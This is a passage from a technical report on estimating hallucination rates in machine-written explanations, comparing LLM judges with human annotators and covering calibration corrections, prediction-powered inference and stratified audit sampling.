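| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
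| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38–0.57 | 0.50–0.62 | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.38 | 0.43–0.61 | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

No judge reached the human kappa of 0.81, although the highest judge kappas fall within its interval. GPT-5.4's labels would have given a hallucination rate of 86% with the faithfulness prompt and 48% with the correctness prompt, compared with 45% from the human labels. The faithfulness prompt hardly affected Claude Opus 4.7's labels, so a judge's general ability does not predict how it will interpret an ambiguous instruction.

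The correctness prompt was also longer and more structured, which could have explained the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues therefore tested GPT-5-mini with a structured prompt about faithfulness and a short one about correctness. Only the change of criterion made a detectable difference. In another check, they removed the extra details from answers, and the false-positive rate under the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

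Every judge missed more hallucinated answers with the correctness prompt. Llama-3-8B missed 65% of them, even though it had passed a simple test of the rule with six made-up cases. A team that checks a judge only on easy examples could overlook such a weakness.

The length of the 200,000 explanations is another concern. The three best judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Explanations of several sentences are closer in length to the second group. An answer with more claims gives both the judge and the annotator more chances to make a mistake.

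### Why checking the flags does not reveal the misses

A natural way to check an automatic measure is to have people review what it flagged. Masimov and colleagues did this for their questions about heart disease. GPT-5.4 answered from memory, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and compared each with five passages from the official guidelines. The researchers then reviewed all 606 refutations from the first round of checking:

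| What the review found | Refutations |
|---|---|
| The claim was a true hallucination | 284 |
| The verifier was wrong and the claim agreed with the guideline | 235 |
| The claim was correct according to another source | 50 |
| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 |

The verifier's *precision*, the share of its flags that were right, was 47% (284 of 606). Counting every flag as a hallucination would have given about twice as many hallucinations as the verifier really found. Many of the 606 flags were repeats, because the researchers checked the answers with four search settings and repeated the whole process three times. The flags covered 160 distinct claims, 59 of which were hallucinations, so the precision was 37% when each claim was counted once.

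A verifier's precision doesn't measure how many hallucinations it misses. Two verifiers that each raised 606 flags and were right about 284 would have the same precision, even if one missed ten hallucinations and the other missed a thousand. To estimate the misses, people also have to read some of the claims that the verifier accepted.

Masimov and colleagues had a clinician review 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. Of these, 89 were a random draw from claims that a second model, GPT-5.4, had also accepted, and 2 were wrong. The other 11 were claims that the second model disputed, and 3 were wrong. Disputed claims were deliberately overrepresented, so the researchers weighted the two groups by their shares in a sample of 300 accepted claims:

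$$\frac{289}{300}\times\frac{2}{89}+\frac{11}{300}\times\frac{3}{11}=3.2\%$$

The verifier accepted 14,274 claims, so an error rate of 3.2% among them would mean that about 452 were wrong. If the accepted claims came from the same first round as the 606 refutations, the verifier caught 284 errors and missed about 452, a sensitivity of 39%. The 95% interval for the error rate, 0.7% to 6.7%, corresponds to a sensitivity from about 75% down to 23%. A sample of 100 claims is large enough to show that the missed errors matter, but too small to estimate their number precisely.

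The verifier was also inconsistent from run to run. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct hallucinations, depending on the search setting, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Those 59 include only hallucinations that at least one run flagged, so both ranges overstate the share of all hallucinations the verifier would catch.

An overall sensitivity can also hide large differences between kinds of error. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, used a rule-based detector to find invented figures in machine-written summaries of financial texts. They compared it with the labels of two annotators on 50 summarised texts:

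| Kind of invented content | Errors in the human labels | Missed by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion" | 88 | 1 (1.1%) |
| Amounts without a currency, such as "3.3 billion" | 73 | 34 (46.6%) |
| Implied figures, such as "maintained stable debt levels" | 35 | 16 (45.7%) |

Li and Liu left out cases where the annotators disagreed, which numbered 8, 24 and 40 for the three kinds. Those were probably the hardest, so the real miss rates may be higher. But part of the 46.6% may come from how cases were classified. The annotators were unsure whether "USD 3.3 billion" should also count as an amount without a currency, and the detector may already have caught many of these figures under the first kind.

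Of the 34 misses in the second row, 32 came from source texts that contained no absolute amounts. For those texts, the detector reported a rate of exactly 0% for this kind of error in all three models, so an automatic check that finds no errors needs the same scrutiny as a manual audit that finds none.

### How AI companies measure factuality

OpenAI used a language-model judge with web access to estimate hallucination rates in ChatGPT traffic for two GPT-5 models and two older ones. The published rates were between 4.5% and 12.9% of claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test of this judge in which people independently assessed claims that it had extracted from responses. Their verdicts matched the judge's in 75% of cases. Staff then looked at the disagreements and found that the judge tended to identify more errors correctly than people did.

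An agreement rate of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how many claims OpenAI tested and how it chose them. If 10% of claims are wrong, a program that marks every claim as correct is right 90% of the time. The 75% figure would also be surprising for a random sample of ordinary traffic. The judge flagged at most 12.9% of claims there, so its flags could account for at most 12.9 of the 25 points of disagreement. People would have had to flag at least 12% of claims that the judge had passed, yet OpenAI found that the judge caught more errors. One explanation is that the test set contained an unusually large share of flagged claims. People also assessed only claims that the judge had extracted, so the comparison could not reveal errors in sentences it had skipped.

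For its tests on public prompts, OpenAI used a method close to FActScore, but with the web in place of Wikipedia. Its o3 model listed the claims in each response, searched for evidence on ten claims at a time, and marked each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI also tested o3 itself, so the model could have favoured its own responses, but it found more than five times as many errors in them as in those of gpt-5-thinking.

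The same system card reports that gpt-5-thinking, without web access, incorrectly answered 40% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In ChatGPT traffic, 4.5% of its claims were incorrect. SimpleQA is useful for comparing models' factual recall, but its error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate in ordinary responses.

System cards from 2026 rely heavily on tests of this kind. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company used SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience, questions with false premises, and ECLeKTic, which asks in 12 languages about facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the ECLeKTic questions wrongly and said it was unsure on 55.2%. These tests measure whether a model knows a fact and whether it admits when it does not, but not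 how often a paragraph of its prose contains a false detail.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also includes the test on conversations that users had flagged for errors. OpenAI warns that the graders and datasets for its safety tests change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores from different cards. The same caution makes sense for hallucination rates, since a new grader can change the rate even if the model's answers stay the same.

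### Agreement, correlation and equal rates

When a paper reports that an automatic measure matches human judgment, the match may be in the label given to each item, the ranking of systems, or the error rate. A measure can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

In the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 with the correctness prompt flagged 397 of the 900 answers (44.1%), and the main annotator flagged 401 (44.6%). The rates are almost equal because the model's 54 false alarms nearly cancelled its 58 misses, but the labels differ on 112 answers.

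That balance depends on how common errors are. Suppose 0.5% of the team's 200,000 explanations are flawed and Claude Opus 4.7 makes mistakes as often as it did in the experiment. It would flag about 855 of the 1,000 flawed explanations and about 21,500 of the 199,000 sound ones, so the reported rate would be 11%, more than 20 times the true rate.

A measure can also match the rate of one system but be useless for comparing several. The coin flip in the FActScore study would be right for a system that scores 50%, but it gives every system that same score. The ranking is guaranteed to match only if the rates match for every system.

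*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt FActScore with openly available models and scored biographies by ten systems. Its scores had a correlation above 0.99 with the original automatic scores, but it rated only 50% of GPT-4's statements as supported, while one of the original estimators had rated 73% as supported. The measures rank the systems in nearly the same order but differ widely in their estimates of how often GPT-4 is wrong.

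An automatic measure can correlate with audit results across systems even if it disagrees with the auditors on individual items. For example, if less reliable systems write longer explanations, a program that flags every long explanation will rank the systems correctly without checking any facts.

**Agreement without correlation.** Suppose a judge catches every wrong date, misses every invented quotation and raises no false alarms. Three systems make different mixtures of these errors:

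| System | Wrong dates | Invented quotations | True rate | Judge's rate | Agreement on items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9% | 99.9% |
| B | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2% | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| C | 0.1% | 2.9% | 3% | 0.1% | 97.1% |

The judge correctly labels at least 97% of items from every system but ranks the systems in the reverse of their correct order, with a correlation of −1.

Correlations across systems often rest on very few of them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data*, had models work out where a photograph was taken and explain their reasoning. Two annotators counted hallucinations in the explanations, such as objects that were not in the picture. The paper reports a correlation of −0.99 between the human evaluation and the automatic scores, with a p-value below 0.01. The annotators had assessed only three systems:

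| System | Hallucinations counted by people | Correct city |
|---|---|---|
| GeoReasoner | 591 | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 82 | 9.2% |
| GeoCoT | 24 | 11.8% |

These totals and city accuracies do give a correlation of −0.99. But with only three systems, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 9% of the time. A p-value below 0.01 would require a correlation stronger than 0.9998. Song and colleagues may have counted several scores per system as separate data points, but those would not be independent. GPT-4o and GeoCoT are also close together and far from GeoReasoner, so the correlation mainly shows that GeoReasoner did much worse than the other two.

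The automatic scores measure whether the model named the right place, so the correlation would not validate them as a measure of hallucination even with a hundred systems. A model can name the right city and justify it with a street sign that does not exist. Testing whether a score detects such errors requires comparing it with human verdicts on individual explanations. Kim, Lee and colleagues did that for their judge of political fact-checks and found almost no relation between its scores and the human verdicts.

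### When a reviewer and a judge disagree

Most of these comparisons treat the human label as correct and count every disagreement as the program's error. One reason is that people decide what the audit is meant to measure. For example, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 sound answers under the faithfulness prompt because it applied a different definition from the annotator's, not because the annotator had missed 381 errors.

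Models can share mistakes, so a second model's agreement is weak support for the first. Masimov and colleagues judged that the verifier was wrong about 235 claims, but GPT-5.4 also refuted 113 of them. Under a majority vote of the two models and the reviewers, those 113 claims would have counted as hallucinations.

The argument for trusting the judge is that reviewers miss errors, as the model-assisted re-checks of human labels showed. If the human label always counts as correct, an error that the judge catches and the reviewer misses counts as a false alarm, so the comparison can never show that the judge is more accurate than the reviewers. OpenAI's inspection of disagreements supports this argument. The company also had little incentive to favor the judge, since a judge that finds more errors makes its own models look worse. But it does not report how many disagreements its staff inspected,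 or whether they knew which verdict came from the judge.

The 113 claims show why neither the reviewers nor the automatic verifier should be assumed correct when they disagree. The clinician confirmed the claims that the review had classified as hallucinations, but the paper doesn't say that anyone confirmed those classified as verifier mistakes. Some of the 113 may therefore be real errors that the reviewers dismissed, and Masimov and colleagues list them for re-examination.

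When a reviewer and the judge disagree about a fact in one of the 200,000 explanations, a third person should settle it by checking the evidence, without knowing which verdict is the judge's. If they disagree about the definition of an error, such as whether an untraceable anecdote counts, the team applies the audit's written rules and may need to correct the judge's prompt.

The third person should also check a random sample of explanations on which the reviewer and the judge agree. If both miss an invented quotation, there is no disagreement to settle, and the explanation stays in the dataset labeled as sound. Formulas that correct a judge's estimate of the hallucination rate usually treat the human labels as correct, so errors in those labels carry over into the corrected rate.

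## Combining a small human audit with many automatic verdicts

Suppose 400 of the 200,000 explanations (0.2%) are flawed, and the team runs an automatic judge on the whole dataset. The judge has 80% sensitivity and a 3% false-positive rate, so it flags 320 of the flawed explanations and 5,988 of the 199,600 sound ones. That makes 6,308 flags, or 3.15% of the dataset, which is almost sixteen times the true rate.

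Several statistical methods combine the judge's verdicts with the reviewers' verdicts, treating the reviewers' as correct. These methods can save reviewers a lot of reading when errors are common. At an error rate of 0.2%, however, some of them give a worse estimate than using the reviewers' verdicts alone.

### Correcting the flag rate

Let *p* be the true hallucination rate, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *r* its false-positive rate. The judge flags a share *s* of the flawed explanations and a share *r* of the sound ones, so the overall flag rate *f* is

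$$f=sp+r(1-p)=r+(s-r)\,p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{f-r}{s-r}$$

In the example, this gives (3.154% − 3%) / (0.80 − 0.03), which is 0.2%. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests for disease.

It works perfectly here because the example supplies the judge's exact error rates. A real team has to estimate them, and the answer is very sensitive to one of the two:

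| Assumed false-positive rate | Assumed sensitivity | Corrected hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 80% | 0.20% |
| 2.5% | 80% | 0.84% |
| 3.5% | 80% | −0.45% |
| 3.0% | 60% | 0.27% |
| 3.0% | 95% | 0.17% |

Correctly flagged errors make up only 0.16 percentage points of the 3.15% flag rate, and the rest is false alarms. A mistake of half a percentage point in the false-positive rate is therefore three times as large as the signal the team is trying to measure.

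To estimate the two error rates, the team needs a *calibration set*, a collection of explanations with both a human verdict and a judge's verdict. Estimating the corrected rate to within 0.1 points would take about 190,000 sound explanations in that set. Reviewers could reach the same precision by reading about 7,700 random explanations and ignoring the judge.

### An interval for the corrected rate

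Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend publishing the corrected rate with an interval that covers uncertainty in both the flags and the calibration set. In this report's notation, its core is

$$\hat p\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{s-r}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{N}+\frac{(1-p)^2\,r(1-r)}{m_0}+\frac{p^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1}}$$

where *N* is the number of explanations the judge labelled, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of sound and flawed explanations in the calibration set. To make the interval more reliable in small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count, and about two of each to the flag count. They also shift the centre slightly and cut off anything below 0% or above 100%.

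Suppose the judge flags 27 of the 900 sound explanations in the calibration set and 80 of the 100 flawed ones. These counts match its true error rates exactly, yet the interval runs from 0% to 1.5%. Nearly all of that width comes from the term for false positives. If reviewers instead read 1,000 random explanations and found two flawed ones, the Clopper–Pearson interval would run from 0.02% to 0.72%, about half as wide.

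At an error rate of 0.2%, reviewers would also have to read about 50,000 explanations to find the 100 flawed ones, so the team would probably plant errors, which the judge may catch more easily than natural ones. The judge's sensitivity matters little when errors are this rare, and most of the calibration effort should go to sound explanations. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing 1,000 calibration labels, about 920 would go to sound explanations and 80 to flawed ones.

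They also worked out when human labels are better used to calibrate a judge than to estimate the rate directly. The judge has to be right at least 85% of the time if half of the items are flawed, and 99.8% of the time if 0.2% are flawed, assuming it is equally accurate on sound and flawed items and has labelled a very large number of them.

Even when the outcome being measured is common, current automatic judges can be too inaccurate to help. Lee and colleagues tested seven on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

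One clear advantage of the correction is that it remains valid when errors are more common in the calibration set than in the dataset, provided that the judge is equally accurate in both on flawed explanations, and likewise on sound ones. A team can therefore build the set in advance and include as many flawed examples as it likes.

### Reusing a calibration set for another model

Calibrating the judge once and using the result for every model can make a comparison between models less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with a calibration shared by both models put Gemma 33.0 points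 behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points that excluded the true difference.

The judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when Qwen had written them than when Gemma had. Fiedler measures this with Youden's index, *J*, which equals sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Because the correction divides by *J*, a low value magnifies the error caused by any mismatch between the calibration set and the texts being tested.

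Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between models, both with intervals. A large difference is a strong warning against shared calibration, but a small one does not make it safe. On maths questions the two models were almost tied, and the difference between the judge's *J* values could have been due to chance. Shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

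The team's judge has a *J* of 0.77, higher than any in these two tests, but it would still be unsafe for comparing rare errors. Suppose a second model also has a true rate of 0.2% but writes longer explanations, and the judge's false-positive rate on them is 3.5%. Correcting with the first model's calibration set gives the second model a rate of 0.85%, so it appears to hallucinate about four times as often as the first. The team needs either a separate calibration set for each model or human verdicts alone.

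### Testing whether the rate is below a limit

Sometimes a team needs only a yes or no, such as whether the hallucination rate is below 1%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, built a test for this that works in three steps:

1. Convert the limit into a flag rate. With the team's judge, a hallucination rate of 1% would produce a flag rate of 3% + 0.77 × 1%, or 3.77%.
2. Subtract a safety margin for chance in the flags and in the calibration set. With the 900 sound and 100 flawed explanations from before, the margin is 0.93 points, which lowers the cut-off to 2.84%.
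3. Pass the dataset only if its flag rate is below the cut-off.

The dataset's flag rate is 3.15%, so it fails, although its true hallucination rate is a fifth of the limit. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cut-off would be 3.70% and the dataset would pass. Feng and colleagues call the loss from estimating those rates the "oracle gap". In a plain audit of 1,000 random explanations, two errors give an upper bound of 0.63% on the hallucination rate, which is low enough to pass.

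The test was designed to keep the risk of wrongly passing a bad model at 5%, whatever the judge's quality. According to the abstract, this guarantee holds for finite samples, but under the theorem the risk can exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be less precise when failures are rare. Their simulated example uses a limit of 25%, and the test also outperformed human labels alone there only when the judge was good enough.

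Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to make such corrections more stable. They estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and restrict the error rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible. This introduces some bias but reduces random variation. In their tests it lowered the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also grouped items by the judge's confidence. Gains of that size would be too small to make up for an estimate that needs 25 times as many labels as plain reading.

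### Prediction-powered inference

The methods so far estimate the judge's two error rates separately. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientific data, skips that step. It starts with the judge's average over the whole dataset and adds the average difference between the human and the judge on the audited items:

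$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all items}}A_i\;+\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited items}}(H_i-A_i)$$

*A* is the automatic verdict and *H* is the human one. Each is 1 for "flawed" and 0 for "sound". If the audited items are a random sample of the dataset, the estimate is right on average, no matter how inaccurate the automatic judge is.

Any single estimate can still be far off. Suppose reviewers find two flawed explanations in 1,000 and the judge flags 32 of the same 1,000. The estimate is 3.154% + (2 − 32) / 1,000, or 0.15%. But the number of flags in the sample varies by chance. If the reviewers still found two errors but the judge flagged 26 explanations, the estimate would be 0.75%. With 37 flags, it would be −0.35%.

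The width of the interval depends mainly on how much the difference *H* − *A* varies from item to item. The method narrows the interval only if that difference varies less than the human verdicts do. Angelopoulos and colleagues give thresholds for a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of item. The last row applies their formula to the team's dataset:

| True rate | The judge must be wrong on fewer than |
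|---|---|
| 50% | 25% of items |
| 10% | about 9.5% of items |
| 0.2% | about 0.2% of items |

When errors are rare, adding a judge's verdicts narrows the interval only if the judge makes mistakes less often than the model that wrote the text. The team's judge is wrong on 3% of explanations. With 1,000 audited explanations, adding its verdicts would give an interval of about ±1.07 percentage points, compared with ±0.28 for the human verdicts alone.

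Prediction-powered inference can save a lot of human labeling when errors are common. In the earlier comparison of seven judges, the annotator marked 45% of answers as hallucinated, and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the annotator on 12% of them. If a large dataset had the same rates, the method would halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision. Angelopoulos and colleagues found a smaller saving in census data, where detecting a link between age and income took 177 labels instead of 282. When they used a poor model to estimate deforestation, the method needed 40 labels, compared with 35 for the ordinary approach.

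### Giving the judge less weight

A later version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

$$\hat p=\bar H_{\text{audited}}+\lambda\,\bigl(\bar A_{\text{all}}-\bar A_{\text{audited}}\bigr)$$

The bars denote averages. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best weight for the team's judge is about 0.05, because a flagged explanation is only about 5 percentage points more likely to be flawed than an unflagged one.

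At the best weight, the judge's verdicts can no longer make the estimate worse, but they don't improve it much either. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the share of human labels that a team can save is roughly *R*², the share of the variation in human verdicts that the judge's verdicts explain. For the team's judge, *R*² is 3.9%, so its verdicts on all 200,000 explanations improve the estimate about as much as 40 extra human verdicts would. If the judge's false-positive rate were 0.1% instead of 3%, *R*² would be 49%. Reducing false positives would therefore help far more than running the same judge on more text.

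The team also has to estimate the best weight from its sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, proved that this estimation can make PPI++ worse than using human labels alone. For normally distributed data, the basic version helps only if the correlation between the two kinds of label exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of human labels. With 1,000 labels the threshold is 0.03, and the team's judge has a correlation of 0.20. But verdicts of 0 and 1 with two errors in 1,000 are far from normally distributed, and the estimated weight would depend on whether the judge flagged those two errors.

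The intervals can also be too narrow if the same labels set the weight and produce the estimate. In a protein-structure experiment with 20 labels, intervals computed this way contained the true value only 87% of the time. Mani and colleagues recommend *cross-fitting*, which uses one half of the labels to set the weight and the other half to make the estimate, then swaps the halves and averages the results.

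Neither version of PPI works well when the human audit finds no errors. PPI++ then finds no relation between the human and automatic verdicts, gives the automatic ones zero weight, and returns a rate of 0% with an interval of zero width. The original version returns an interval of about ±1.1 points. The human verdicts alone give an upper bound of 0.3%, which is more useful than either result.

### Auditing flagged and unflagged explanations separately

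The team can also use the judge's flags to choose which explanations people read. It draws a stratified sample from the 6,308 flagged explanations and the 193,692 unflagged ones. Only the human verdicts count toward the estimate, so the judge's mistakes cannot bias it.

Suppose reviewers read 500 explanations from each group. About 5% of the flagged explanations are flawed, so reviewers find about 25 errors there. Of the unflagged explanations, 80 are flawed, or 0.04%, so a sample of 500 has an 81% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the weighted estimate is 3.15% × 5% + 96.85% × 0%, or 0.16%.

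That estimate is close to the truth, but it could easily have been different. Each unflagged explanation in the sample represents 387 others, so a single error among the sampled ones would have raised the estimate to 0.35%.

The upper bound worsens most. Finding no errors in 500 unflagged explanations is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.6% in that group, or about 1,155 flawed explanations. Finding none in a simple random sample of 1,000 would have given an upper bound of about 600 for the whole dataset. The reviewing time was the same, but the reviewers spent half of it on the flagged 3% of the dataset, which revealed nothing about the other 97%.

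The comparison with a clean sample is a little unfair, since at a true rate of 0.2% only 14% of simple random samples would be clean. A sample with the expected two errors gives an upper bound of about 1,260 flawed explanations. But the divided audit also needs to allow for errors in the flagged group. If the team splits the 5% risk of error equally between the groups, the upper bounds are about 460 flawed explanations in the flagged group and 1,420 in the unflagged group, or 1,880 in total. The simple random sample still gives the smaller upper bound.

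In exchange, the team gets 25 real errors instead of two. It can use them to see what kinds of mistake the model makes and decide whether to change its prompts. The team can also be 97.5% confident that the dataset contains at least about 200 errors.

### Dividing the reading time

How much time each group deserves depends on what the team wants to know. The next table compares four ways to divide 1,000 readings, using the rates in the example:

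| Flagged read | Unflagged read | Errors found, on average | Standard error of the estimated rate | Flawed unflagged explanations still possible if reviewers find none there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 968 | 2.0 | 0.14 points | 600 |
| 260 | 740 | 13.5 | 0.08 points | 780 |
| 500 | 500 | 25.6 | 0.09 points | 1,155 |
| 900 | 100 | 45.7 | 0.20 points | 5,700 |

The first row divides the readings in proportion to each group's share of the dataset, which is hardly better than ignoring the flags. The second gives the most precise estimate of the rate. It uses *Neyman allocation*, which makes the sample from each group proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (Singh, 2026) uses this rule for rare events. The flagged group is small, but its verdicts vary much more, so it gets about a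 quarter of the readings.

The standard deviations depend on the error rates the team is trying to estimate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends estimating them from a pilot. This worked well in a simulation with online comments, 5.9% of which were positive cases. But in the team's dataset, a pilot of 100 unflagged explanations would contain no errors 96% of the time. The estimated standard deviation for that group would then be zero, and the rule would assign every remaining reading to the flagged group. The team should instead assume a small but positive error rate for the unflagged group, such as 0.05%, and fix the split before reading.

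Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested these choices in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using collections that people had already fully labelled. They divided the items into ten groups by the judge's score and sampled each group in proportion to its size. Adding a correction like the one in prediction-powered inference reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the scores. Unequal sampling sometimes helped more, but it made the estimates worse when the judge was confident about items on which human verdicts varied.

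Liu and colleagues therefore suggest starting with proportional sampling. This makes sense for their data, which mostly recorded which of two answers people preferred. But when errors are as rare as the team's, proportional sampling saves only about 4% of the labels, so moderately oversampling the flagged group is worth the risk if the aim is to estimate the rate.

They also tested a more adaptive approach, in which early human labels determined where to collect the rest. On a set of 19 question-answering systems it often gave better estimates, but the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most methods for combining labels assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier verdicts. If reviewers find an error about Canberra and then read every other explanation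 about Canberra, they should exclude those extra readings from the estimate.

Reviewers who want to remove errors will find them faster in the flagged group. Reading all 6,308 flagged explanations would take about 526 hours and find 320 of the 400 errors, while finding that many by reading at random would take more than 13,000 hours. Removing those 320 errors would leave 80 in the dataset. But if the team then read 1,000 unflagged explanations and found no errors, the upper bound on errors in that group would still be about 580, barely below the 600 the team could have had without the judge.

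The flags can lower the bound if the team has separate evidence of the judge's sensitivity. If the judge flags 80 of 100 planted errors, its sensitivity is probably at least 71%. The 320 errors found among the flagged explanations would then be at least 71% of all errors, so there would be at most about 450 in total and 130 unflagged. This argument fails if the judge catches planted errors more easily than natural ones.

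For the 200,000 explanations, the safest plan is to read a simple random sample of 1,000 to calculate the published bound, then spend any further time on flagged explanations. Reading another 500 explanations, all flagged, would take about 42 hours and find about 25 errors to correct. The team would report these errors separately and leave them out of the hallucination rate.
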